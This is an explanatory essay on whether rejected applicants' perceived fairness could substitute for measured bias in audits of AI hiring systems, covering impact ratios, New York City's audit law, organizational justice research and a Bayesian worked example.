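# Perceived fairness as a substitute for measured bias in audits of AI hiring systems

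## AI hiring systems, bias audits and two meanings of fairness

An AI hiring system is software that scores, ranks, filters or interviews job applicants, with or without a human making the final decision. Some of these systems have favoured one sex or race over another, and the usual check for this is a bias audit. An auditor, normally independent of the system's maker, calculates the rate at which the system passed applicants from each group, and the difference between these rates is the measured bias.

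Anyone can survey applicants rejected by an AI hiring system about how fair the process seemed, without asking the vendor. If their answers varied with measured bias, auditors could use them in the many cases where they cannot get the data to calculate bias. Whether the answers do vary this way is an empirical question, but the terms need defining first, because "fair" means different things in an audit and in a questionnaire.

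### Where the software acts

Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2024), in *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment*, divide hiring into sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection, and AI can be used at any of these stages. Sourcing software influences who sees an advertisement or whom a recruiter approaches. Screening software sorts applications. Chatbots and automated video systems conduct some interviews. The manager who makes the final choice may still see an AI-generated score.

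An application can fail at the screening stage before anyone opens it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how, using records from a vendor called pymetrics. Applicants for jobs with its clients play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the employer sees "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants.

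Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read. They could not see what recruiters did next, and some clients preferred several tiers to two labels, but the assumption still seems reasonable at that volume.

The share of employers that screen this way is less certain than the usual figure suggests. Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, an interview with three of the researchers, cites a World Economic Forum estimate that more than 90% of employers use automated systems to screen applicants. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), puts the share at 90% of US employers and calls the tools AI. "Automated systems" is the safer term, because an automated filter can be as simple as a rule that discards anyone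 without a degree. The paper's figure of over 90% also comes from a 2021 report, and a 2024 survey cited by Mujtaba and Mahapatra found only one recruiter in four using AI in any capacity. So nearly all large employers automate some of the sorting, and an unknown but smaller share use machine learning to do it. The pressure to automate is growing. Companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI.

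### What an auditor calculates

Suppose 200 white and 100 Black people apply for one job, and the system passes 100 of the white applicants and 35 of the Black applicants.

| Group | Applied | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system advances or recommends. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Here, 35 of 100 Black applicants passed and the highest selection rate for any group was 0.50, so the impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 signals possible discrimination. At least 40 Black applicants would have had to pass for the system to reach that threshold.

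A ratio alone takes no account of luck. If the position had drawn a fifth as many people, with 20 of 40 white and 7 of 20 Black applicants passing, the ratio would still be 0.70, but two or three different decisions would have closed much of the gap. A significance test asks how easily chance could produce a difference of the observed size if the system really passed both groups at the same rate. The version that Bommasani and colleagues use starts from the selection rate of both groups together, here 135 of 300, or 0.45, and divides the observed gap by the gap that chance typically produces:

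$$z = \frac{0.50 - 0.35}{\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx 2.46$$

The conventional threshold for z is 1.96. Chance alone produces a z at least that far from zero about one time in twenty. For a z of 2.46, the figure is between one and two times in a hundred. In the shrunken version z is only 1.10, so an auditor could not rule out chance. With very large groups, the test can flag a real difference that few people would call serious. If each group has 10,000 applicants, for example, selection rates of 50% and 48% give a z of about 2.8 and an impact ratio of 0.96. Bommasani and colleagues therefore use "adverse impact", the US legal term for a disparity in selection rates, only when the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

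The main official source of the four-fifths rule was a set of guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, voted 2–1 to rescind them, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). The human resources association SHRM also reported the final rule in *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Employers remain liable under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it. The vote doesn't change how the ratio is calculated, and nearly all the research on hiring systems so far uses 0.8 as the threshold.

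An impact ratio compares actual applicants, who may differ in more than race. A correspondence test avoids this problem. Researchers send employers fictitious applications that are equally good on paper but include a name or other detail that signals the applicant's group, then compare how often employers reply to each group. In the largest such study, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues report that the study found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions.

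Correspondence tests show what an employer did with an application, but not whether a program or a person made the decision. They also work poorly on a system like pymetrics, where the fictitious applicant would have to play games.

### Single positions and pooled figures

For that kind of system, nothing substitutes well for the vendor's own records, which outsiders almost never see. Bommasani and colleagues had records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement with the vendor, pymetrics, the company could not edit or veto the research. Pymetrics was a favourable case because it tried to remove bias from each model it built, and its own published analysis had found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

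Pooled across all positions, the new data are consistent with the company's account. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is about 0.90, well above 0.8.

The result changes when each position is analysed separately. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.32%, counting only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. These shares are corrected for the false positives expected from running hundreds of tests at once; without the correction they are 17.6% and 8.5%. The affected positions were popular, receiving 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the rate of the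 most favoured group, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone through.

The running example shows how a total can hide this. Suppose the system also screens applicants for a warehouse position, where it passes 70 of 200 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants. There the bias runs the other way, and the impact ratio for white applicants is 0.70. Across both positions, the system passes 170 of 400 white applicants and 85 of 200 Black applicants. Both rates are 42.5%, so the pooled impact ratio is 1.00. Each position would fail the four-fifths rule by itself, but an auditor who receives only the totals would see no disparity.

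Averaging can hide a biased position even without an opposite bias to cancel it, because a few dozen unbiased positions will dilute its effect until it is too small to notice. In the pymetrics data, grouping positions by occupation was enough to hide almost all the disparities. The only groups with a ratio below 0.8 were Black and Asian applicants for architecture and engineering jobs.

Federal guidelines treated discrimination as a matter of particular jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should calculate impact ratios for each position. This also makes sense apart from the guidelines, because people apply for particular positions. Favouring one applicant for warehouse work doesn't help another whom the system screened out of a finance job.

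More than 60% of applicants in the data did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups, so the researchers expect their counts to be too low. They had no measure of how good the applicants were. Adverse impact can prompt a legal investigation, but it does not prove a violation. The results come from one vendor with an unusual method, and a program that reads résumés might behave differently. The data also do not explain the disparities. Bana told Smith she guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race, and that the workforces used to train the models were probably not very diverse.

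In the same records, 10% of the people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them. If the four decisions had been independent, with each applicant facing the average rejection rate, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. The gap suggests that models from one vendor, given the same stored gameplay, tend to reject the same people, so several rejections may not be independent judgments.

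### What New York City requires

The best-known law on the subject is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023. An employer there may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the results, and applicants have been notified. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

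Under the Rules of the City of New York, the auditor of a tool that passes or rejects applicants must calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group's members who scored above the median for the whole sample. Auditors make these calculations by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

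The calculation leaves out many people. The law does not require audits to cover age, disability or pregnancy. An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in practice often removes Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants. People whose race or sex is unknown appear only as a count, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, bars auditors from inferring the missing data. The city's rule takes its categories from a federal form on which companies reported the make-up of their workforce. The EEOC voted on 8 December 2026 to drop that reporting requirement, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

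The law also sets no passing score for an audit. DCWP does not require statistical significance or any particular action when the results look bad, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. Auditors may combine data from several employers and from different kinds of job. An employer with the two positions in the example above could have an auditor combine their data, then publish an impact ratio of 1.00 and still comply with the law.

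Employers' disclosures under these rules are uneven. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search of more than a year that found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. The paper also summarises an earlier search by another team, which found that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because a single audit contains many ratios and counts among the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

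Missing data are the more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and in several audits for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone of unknown race belonged to one group. If 50 more applicants in the running example had not stated their race, the published impact ratio would still be 0.70. But if all 50 were Black and the system rejected them all, the Black selection rate would be 35 of 150, or 23%, and the true ratio would be 0.47. If the system passed them all, the rate would be 85 of 150, and the ratio 1.13. Across the real audits, 70% of impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under the worst assumption. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold. If the unknown applicants have a similar racial make-up to the known ones, the share drops to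 28%.

Some audits barely described the tool. The rules allow auditors to use "test data" when there is too little real data, and one audit generated its applicants' scores with a random number function. In 62% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool was for, and they knew of no enforcement action by DCWP when they wrote. Audits that count decisions have therefore worked less well in New York than they could in principle. A replacement would only have to improve on audits as they are actually done, which is easier than improving on ideal ones.

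### Perceived fairness and perceived discrimination

Bias is measured across a set of decisions, so no single applicant has an impact ratio. Perceived fairness is how fair an individual applicant says the process or the decision was, usually on a rating scale.

Perceived fairness can differ from measured bias because people judge much more than selection rates, which they rarely know. Mujtaba and Mahapatra, who review both statistical measures and organisational psychology, list the outcome, the procedure, the respect people received and the explanation they were given among the things people judge. They add that a job seeker's trust will affect perceived fairness even when developers have addressed the statistical measures. Trust in this area is low. They cite a 2023 figure of 71% opposed to AI making the final hiring decision, and someone with that view may rate any automated rejection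 as unfair, whatever the system's impact ratio.

Perceived discrimination is the narrower belief, held by an applicant, that race, sex, age, disability or another group trait affected the decision. A white applicant for an accounting job might rate the process two out of seven for fairness because he thought a balloon-popping game was an absurd way to choose accountants, without believing that race affected the decision. A Black applicant for the same job might suspect that race counted against her but rate the process five because the employer replied quickly and explained each step. If the only survey question were "How fair was the process?", the scores would mislead an auditor interested in racial bias, because the applicant who suspected it gave the higher score.

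Perceived discrimination seems a more natural substitute for an impact ratio than perceived fairness, since it at least concerns the same subject. But it is still a person's belief about one decision, usually formed without seeing anyone else's result. Evidence about perceived fairness also does not automatically apply to perceived discrimination, or the reverse. For instance, a finding that a friendlier rejection message raises fairness ratings does not show whether the message changes anyone's suspicion that race played a part.

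### When an auditor would want a proxy

A proxy is a measure used in place of one that is harder to obtain, and measurements of bias are often very hard to obtain. Vendors seldom share their records. Bommasani told Smith that outsiders can rarely use hiring systems without buying them, so researchers cannot run their own tests as they might on a search engine. In interviews cited by Gerchick and colleagues, even auditors hired by employers described serious trouble getting the data they needed.

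Besides the decisions, the auditor needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. In the pymetrics case, each employer decided whether the vendor could collect this information, and nearly 60% of applicants have no race on record. For age and disability, which New York leaves out, there may be no figures.

Applicants are easy to reach and know their own age, race and disabilities. One survey could ask them how fair the process was and which groups they belong to. This convenience would justify using a fairly crude proxy, but even a crude proxy has to pass three tests to be useful.

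A substitute for measured bias has to change when bias changes. If the system in the running example changed so that 50 of the 100 Black applicants passed instead of 35, the impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 1.00, and fairness ratings should improve by enough for an auditor to notice. If the system got worse, ratings should fall. Ratings that stay the same in both cases carry no information about bias, however sincerely people answer.

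A substitute measure must also stay the same when bias stays the same. Suppose the employer keeps the system unchanged, with 35 of 100 Black applicants passing, but rewrites the rejection email. If fairness ratings rise, an auditor relying on them would conclude that the system had become less biased, even though its decisions had not changed. A measure could pass the previous test by responding to changes in bias and still fail this one by responding to other things as well. An auditor who saw a low score would then be unable to tell whether bias or something else had caused it.

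Finally, a substitute measure has to keep working once people know it is in use. An employer whose licence to use a system depends on applicants' ratings has a reason to raise them in the easiest way, which may be to change the email applicants receive rather than the model. Rejected applicants who know that a low rating could hurt the company have a reason to give one. Audits based on decisions can also be manipulated. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models that produce the most favourable numbers. But an employer can change an honestly calculated impact ratio only by changing who gets through, whereas ratings can change while every decision stays the same.

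## How rejected applicants judge whether a decision was fair

In the 1960s, psychologists began studying how people react to other people's decisions, first in experiments about pay and later in courts, workplaces and hiring. Nearly all of this research concerns human decision makers, but it carries over to software fairly well because the process hardly differs for the applicant, who fills in a form, perhaps takes a test, waits, and gets an answer.

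A rejected applicant may find any of three things unfair. Distributive justice is the fairness of the outcome, which here means who got through. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how the decision maker reached that outcome. Interactional justice is the fairness of the treatment applicants received along the way. *Perceived algorithmic fairness* (Ochmann, Michels and colleagues, 2024) divides it into interpersonal justice (politeness and respect) and informational justice (adequate explanations). Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) note in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, a review of 45 samples, that all three are perceptions.

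Distributive justice seems closest to measured bias, since both concern outcomes. In the standard theory of it, J. Stacy Adams's equity theory of 1965, people compare their own contributions and rewards with other people's. A rejected applicant knows her own qualifications and result, but usually nothing about anyone else's. She may also overrate her qualifications. Brockner and Wiesenfeld cite research showing that people generally have a high opinion of what they contribute. So many people will think they deserved the job after any rejection, biased or not.

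A rejected applicant has a reason to examine the hiring procedure because, according to Brockner and Wiesenfeld, people look hardest for explanations when an event is bad or unexpected. She can examine only what the employer let her see: the advertisement, the test, the speed of the reply, and the wording of the email.

### Control and standing

John Thibaut and Laurens Walker founded the study of procedural fairness with *Procedural Justice* (1975). They staged simulated legal disputes and asked the parties how fair the trial had been. They distinguished decision control (a say in the verdict) from process control (the chance to present evidence before someone else decides). Parties with process control tended to rate a trial as fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker's explanation, known as the instrumental account, is that people want control over the evidence because they expect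 it to bring them a better result.

An applicant screened by software has no decision control and little process control. She chooses what goes into her résumé, but if the program reads only job titles and dates, most of her choices have no effect.

In *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (1977), Robert Folger called the opportunity to be heard "voice" and compared people who could tell a decision maker what they thought with people who could not. He and his colleagues later coined the term "fair process effect" for the finding that people accept a bad outcome more readily when they think the process was fair.

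People can see a decision as fairer when they have given their opinion, even if it came too late to affect the result. E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), in which an experimenter set students a target for a work task. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter settled the target, some gave it only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and the rest had no say. Students who spoke beforehand gave the highest fairness ratings, which fits the instrumental account that people value voice only for its influence on the result. But that account doesn't explain why those who spoke too late still gave higher ratings than those who never spoke.

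Lind and Tom Tyler had already offered an explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). People care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and they judge that standing by how authorities treat them. Listening to someone shows respect even if it doesn't change the decision. This relational account is a problem for using perceived fairness as a proxy for bias, because an employer could add a comment box to its rejection email and expect higher fairness ratings without changing the model.

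The relational account may not fit job applicants, who don't yet belong to the organisation and may never hear from it again. Ryan and Ployhart (2000) make this objection in *Applicants' Perceptions of Selection Procedures and Decisions*, citing an argument by Tyler and Robyn Dawes that people without strong social bonds judge more by self-interest. They also warn against assuming that findings about employees hold for applicants.

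Some recent evidence suggests that applicants value an appeal for the standing it gives them, and not only for correcting mistakes. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 US job seekers choose eight times between two hypothetical AI hiring systems. The systems varied at random in features such as who made the decision, whether a rejected applicant could appeal for a human review, and how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected. Job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted it only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at 30%. But the descriptions did not state how often appeals succeeded, and some respondents may have assumed that an error-prone employer would also run a poor appeal.

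### The rules people apply

Neither account specifies which features make a procedure look fair. Gerald Leventhal proposed six in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980):

- **Consistency**: the same standards apply to everyone, and over time.
- **Bias suppression**: self-interest and preconceptions do not influence the decision.
- **Accuracy**: the decision rests on good information.
- **Correctability**: people can get a bad decision changed.
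- **Representativeness**: the process takes account of everyone it affects.
- **Ethicality**: the process fits people's moral standards.

Bias suppression is the best argument for using perceived fairness as a proxy. If people count freedom from bias as part of fairness, a survey about fairness is partly a survey about bias. There is also evidence that job seekers care about bias. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, an independent bias audit raised the probability that someone would choose a system by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 15.6 points for an appeal and about 27 for involving a human in the decision. Wang and colleagues had expected the audit to have a smaller effect because it protects groups and gives no individual a second chance.

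But Leventhal's rule concerns the decision maker's motives, whereas measured bias is a difference in results. A manager's dislike of a group often leads to biased results, but software can produce them without any such motive. A model trained on a company's current employees has no self-interest and no dislike of anyone, yet it may pass 35% of Black applicants and 50% of white ones. An applicant who asks herself whether anyone was prejudiced against her could correctly answer no.

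The other five rules also dilute the effect of suspected bias on the overall rating. Suppose, for simplicity, that people score a process from 1 to 7 on each rule and that their overall rating is the average. A process scores 5 on everything except correctability, where it scores 3 because there is no appeal, so the average is about 4.7. Applicants then start to suspect bias, the bias suppression score drops to 2, and the average falls to about 4.2. If the employer now offers an appeal and correctability rises to 6, the average returns to 4.7. The suspicion is as strong as before, but the overall rating no longer shows it. Real people surely weight the rules unequally, but any weighting that counts more than one rule can produce the same result.

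*The Perceived Fairness of Selection Systems* (Gilliland, 1993) applies research on organizational justice to hiring, and its model has been the basis for much of the later work. It lists ten procedural rules that applicants use to judge fairness. Four concern the formal procedure, three the information the employer gives, and three how people treat the applicant. AI screening could break each of these rules.

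| Rule | What applicants look for | How AI screening could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Job relatedness | The test has to do with the job | A reaction-time game screens applicants for a bookkeeping job |
| Opportunity to perform | They can show what they are able to do | The program ignores a designer's portfolio and scores only her job titles |
| Reconsideration opportunity | They can ask for a review or try again | The rejection comes from an address that accepts no replies |
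| Consistency of administration | Everyone faces the same conditions | A video interview freezes and one applicant loses half her answer |
| Feedback | They hear back promptly and learn something | The employer sends a form email four months later |
| Selection information | They know how the employer will judge them and why | Nobody mentions that software will score the recording |
| Honesty | The employer tells the truth | The website promises that a recruiter reads every application, but software rejects most of them first |
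| Interpersonal effectiveness | They meet with warmth and respect | A chatbot keeps getting the applicant's name wrong |
| Two-way communication | They can ask questions and say their piece | A recorded interview leaves no room for questions |
| Propriety of questions | Nobody asks anything intrusive or prejudiced | A chatbot asks whether she plans to have children |

None of Gilliland's ten procedural rules is bias suppression. The nearest is propriety of questions, which would cover the chatbot in the last row but not a model that scores women lower without asking them anything. Discrimination appears elsewhere in his model. According to Ryan and Ployhart, its salience, meaning how readily it comes to an applicant's mind, affects how fair she judges the hiring decision itself to be. Salience could be high even when the software is unbiased, if the employer has a bad reputation.

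A biased system could appear to applicants to satisfy all ten rules. For example, researchers usually measure job relatedness in two parts: face validity, which is whether a test looks relevant to the job, and perceived predictive validity, which is whether the applicant thinks the results would identify good workers. A program that scores accounting experience would do well on both even if it marked down Black accountants, while a balloon-popping game would do badly on both even with an impact ratio of 1.00.

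### How the result changes the rating

How carefully applicants apply these rules depends on the result. In a 1978 experiment by LaTour, which Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, 99 male students played company presidents on trial. In one version, each side chose its own lawyer. In the less fair version, the court picked one lawyer to represent both sides. On one nine-point measure, students who lost under the less fair version averaged 1.45, while those who won under it averaged 8.83. That result is extreme, and on another measure winners under the same version averaged only 5.25.

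In a 1985 experiment by Lind and Lissak, students played defendants, and some learned that the judge was friendly with the opposing lawyer. Those who then lost were highly dissatisfied with the procedure, while those who won were especially satisfied, apparently because they credited the procedure with overcoming the friendship. The result is mildly encouraging for using rejected applicants' ratings as a proxy for bias, since evidence of bias lowered ratings a great deal only among the losers. But the students had been given that evidence, and rejected applicants may not have any.

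Across the studies they reviewed, Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that procedure matters most when the outcome is bad, and that the outcome matters most when the procedure is unfair. People are often content if either the process or the result is good, but they react especially negatively when both are bad.

Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke had Dutch students imagine applying for a job they badly wanted, then varied whether they got it and how accurate the selection procedure was. Accuracy affected fairness ratings more among students who did not get the job than among those who did. Gilliland and Beckstein surveyed 106 authors who had submitted articles to the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. The quality of the editor's explanation was more closely related to perceived fairness among rejected authors than among those invited to revise. Unlike in the experiment, causation could run the other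 way in this survey, since an author who resents a rejection may well find the explanation poor.

The count of 45 samples makes the pattern look more universal than it is, because the review's main table includes only studies that found a significant interaction on at least one major measure. A footnote names eight others that found none or found the reverse. Brockner and Wiesenfeld chose not to combine the results statistically in a meta-analysis because the studies measured such different things. Ryan and Ployhart also point to conflicting findings in research on applicants specifically. Their own 1997 study found that procedures mattered most when people saw the outcome as fair. One possible explanation they suggest is that rejected applicants often have other offers, so a bad process at one employer matters less to them. The effect also depends on which kind of intention the researchers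 ask about.

Folger's referent cognitions theory offers an explanation for why a bad outcome directs attention to the procedure. It holds that people feel resentment when they can easily imagine a better result and the procedure does nothing to justify the one they got. He and his colleagues tested this on 60 female students, all of whom lost out after the experimenter changed the rules of a task. Half believed they would have done better under the old rules, and half received a good explanation for the change. Anger and resentment were greatest among those who believed they would have done better and got no good explanation.

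In hiring, the imagined alternative can involve race or sex. A rejected applicant might think she would have got through if her name had been Emily. The theory does not require her to be right, and a convincing explanation would reduce her resentment whether or not the explanation was true.

### Why some rejected people blame themselves

Reactions to the employer and judgements of oneself can move in opposite directions. The exceptions in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review were mostly measures of self-evaluation. Schroth and Shah, for example, told 61 students after a managerial assessment whether a recruiter would have hired them. They described the procedure to some as objective, consistent and accurate, and to others as unfair. The students' self-esteem showed the reverse of the usual pattern.

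In *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to a Selection System*, Gilliland (1994) selected or rejected 260 students for paid work and varied how closely the selection test was related to the job. Brockner and Wiesenfeld count the result for self-efficacy (people's confidence that they could do the work) among the reversals.

Ryan and Ployhart report "some evidence" of lower self-perceptions after rejection by a fair procedure. The likely reason is that an unfair procedure gives a rejected person an excuse. Someone who loses a random draw learns nothing about her ability, but someone who fails a careful, relevant test has reason to conclude that she wasn't good enough. Ryan and Ployhart also report that only when the procedure seemed fair did people selected for a position credit stable causes within themselves, while those rejected pointed to outside causes. So a rejected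 applicant may defend her self-image and still lose some confidence.

Even if it is only a tendency, self-blame is a serious problem for using perceived fairness as a proxy for bias. Suppose the biased system in the running example rejects a Black applicant whom it would have passed if she were white. The games ran smoothly, the email was polite and the employer explained what the test measured. She concludes that she did badly, rates the process 6 out of 7 and doesn't suspect discrimination. Ratings like hers would be most misleading at the employers that had worked hardest to make the process look fair.

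### What surveys of applicants have found

*Applicant Reactions to Selection Procedures* (Hausknecht, Day and Thomas, 2004) is a meta-analysis of 86 samples with 48,750 participants. Applicants who thought well of a selection process tended to think well of the employer, and were more willing to accept an offer or recommend the employer to others. Face validity and perceived predictive validity were strong predictors of how fair applicants thought the procedure was. Applicants who had done well on the test, or thought they had, also tended to view the process more favorably.

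The average correlation between applicants' perceptions and their sex, age or ethnic background was close to zero. If perceptions tracked measured bias, one might expect groups that a test disadvantages to rate it lower. The near-zero correlation is evidence against using perceptions as a proxy for bias, but it is not strong evidence. An average over many employers can hide differences in opposite directions, as a pooled impact ratio can, and many studies asked applicants for their views before they knew their results.

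Later meta-analyses had similar results. Donald Truxillo and colleagues (2009) found that giving applicants an explanation improved their perceptions of fairness. Neil Anderson, Jesús Salgado and Ute Hülsheger (2010) found that people in many countries prefer interviews and work samples to most other hiring methods. A method's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is biased, since unstructured interviews leave plenty of room for the interviewer's prejudices.

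Ryan and Ployhart had already reviewed the research from 1985 to 1999 and criticised much of it, including their own. Several of their complaints bear directly on using ratings in an audit:

- **Researchers measured fairness inconsistently.** Some questions concerned one test and others the whole process. Some asked about the applicant's own result and others about results in general. Two audits with different questionnaires might not be comparable.
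- **They seldom varied the rules.** Many studies showed that people who thought a process was consistent also thought it was fair. Few made the process more or less consistent to see whether ratings changed. In a study of a professional licensing exam, the only rule that affected fairness ratings was job relatedness, which was also the only one on which candidates judged the exam negatively.
- **They often asked before the decision.** Acceptance or rejection clearly influences perceptions, so ratings from before and after the decision are not interchangeable.
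- **They rarely recorded prior attitudes.** Only about 10% of studies measured anything before the selection process began. Someone who already admires a company may rate its tests generously.
- **They rarely observed behaviour.** Perceptions of the process did not predict who dropped out of it. Interviews with people who had withdrawn suggested that unfairness was the reason for fewer than 10% of them.

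*Applicant Perspectives During Selection*, a 2017 review in the *Journal of Management*, found that research designs had improved and that applicants' reactions to selection affect what they think and do. This gives employers a reason to care about applicants' opinions. Auditors need to know whether those opinions depend on bias, which is a separate question.

In research discussed by Ryan and Ployhart, Black applicants rated an ability test as fairer than white applicants did at employers with strong affirmative action programmes and visible minority leaders. At a law enforcement agency with poor relations with the local minority community, Black applicants viewed every part of the process more negatively than white applicants, although the differences were small. The obvious difference between these settings is what applicants knew about the employer. That knowledge may be a reasonable,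 though indirect, clue to how an organisation treats people, but it would stay the same if the employer replaced a biased test with an unbiased one the next day.

Another study in the review suggests that better information might help. Truxillo and Bauer examined opinions of banding, which treats test scores within a certain range as equal. Black and white employees seeking promotion differed in their views, but outside applicants for entry-level jobs did not. Truxillo and Bauer suggest this was because the employees knew more about the procedure and how the organisation used it.

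### Predictions for rejections by AI

Automated rejections are likely to get low fairness ratings generally, because they tend to break several of Gilliland's rules at once. The applicant has nobody to question, gets no useful feedback and often cannot ask for a review. This applies equally to biased and unbiased systems.

Visible changes to the hiring process should raise fairness ratings even if the model stays the same, most of all among rejected applicants. Experiments on AI hiring have since tested many such changes, such as adding explanations or human involvement.

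Bias can also affect ratings through the result, and this is the one route that does not depend on applicants noticing anything. Suppose that everyone who passes the screen rates it 6 out of 7 and everyone who fails rates it 3. In the running example, 50% of white and 35% of Black applicants pass, so the average rating is 4.50 for white applicants and 4.05 for Black applicants. The gap is the difference in selection rates multiplied by the effect of passing:

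$$(0.50 - 0.35) \times (6 - 3) = 0.45$$

If the system passed 50% of each group, the gap in average ratings would disappear. Ratings would therefore respond to bias, but only in a survey that included the people who passed. Among rejected applicants alone, both groups would average 3. The gap would also shrink if a kinder email raised rejected applicants' ratings from 3 to 4.5. It would then be 0.15 × 1.5, or about 0.23, with every decision unchanged. An auditor who knew each person's group and whether they had passed could calculate the impact ratio directly.

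Applicants' fairness ratings should respond to bias only when applicants can notice it. If a video interview program repeatedly fails to find a dark-skinned applicant's face, she has seen a real defect, and her low rating would be informative. The models that Bommasani and colleagues studied gave applicants no such sign, because the differences appeared only in the scores.

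## What one rejected applicant can tell about bias

A rejected applicant knows her own result and has an opinion of her own merits. She may also have a notice that software would assess her, or a sentence of explanation in the rejection email. She doesn't have the other applicants' results or anyone's score, including her own.

A rejected applicant often doesn't know that software was involved. *Navigating Automated Hiring* (Armstrong and Metaxa, 2025) cites earlier research in which job applicants had dealt with automated tools without realising it. Even in New York, which has notice and audit rules, employers have a lot of discretion over whether the rules cover their tool and where they post the audit results. The paper also cites a study concluding that job seekers can hardly access the audits.

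### What one rejection is worth

She can still draw an inference from the rejection itself. In the running example, the system rejects a Black applicant with probability 0.65, and a fair system, which would pass half of each group, rejects her with probability 0.50. Suppose that before applying she put the chance of this bias at 10%. That is close to the share of positions at which Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new suspicion:

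$$P(\text{biased} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.65}{0.10 \times 0.65 + 0.90 \times 0.50} = \frac{0.065}{0.515} \approx 0.126$$

Of 1,000 Black applicants in her position, 100 face a biased system, which rejects 65 of them. The other 900 face a fair one, which rejects 450. So 65 of the 515 rejected applicants, or 12.6%, faced a biased system. Her rejection raises the probability of bias only slightly from 10%, because the fair system also rejects half its applicants. If she had passed, the probability would have fallen to 7.2%.

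The evidence is 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3 times as probable if the system is biased as if it is not. Multiplying the odds of bias by this likelihood ratio gives the new odds, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1.3 to 9.

The ratio depends on how strong a candidate she thinks she is. If a fair system would pass her 80% of the time and bias lowers that by the same 15 points, her probability of rejection is 0.35 under the biased system and 0.20 under the fair one, and her suspicion should rise to 16.3%. For a weak candidate with a 20% chance under the fair system, it should rise only to 11.7%. Confident applicants are therefore right to suspect more, provided their confidence is justified. But a strong candidate also has to consider that the system may be inaccurate, rejecting good accountants more or less at random with no bias against anyone.

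It is less likely that race changed a rejected applicant's result than that the system is biased. A fair system would have passed 50 of the 100 Black applicants, and the biased one passed 35. If the biased system passed nobody whom the fair one would have rejected, bias changed the result for 15 of the 65 rejected applicants, and the other 50 would have been rejected anyway. So even an applicant who is certain that the system is biased should put the chance that bias caused her rejection at 15/65, or 23%. An applicant who thought, before she was rejected, that there was a 10% chance the system was biased should put it at about 3%. If a survey asked rejected applicants whether race changed their result, a rational respondent would nearly always answer "probably not".

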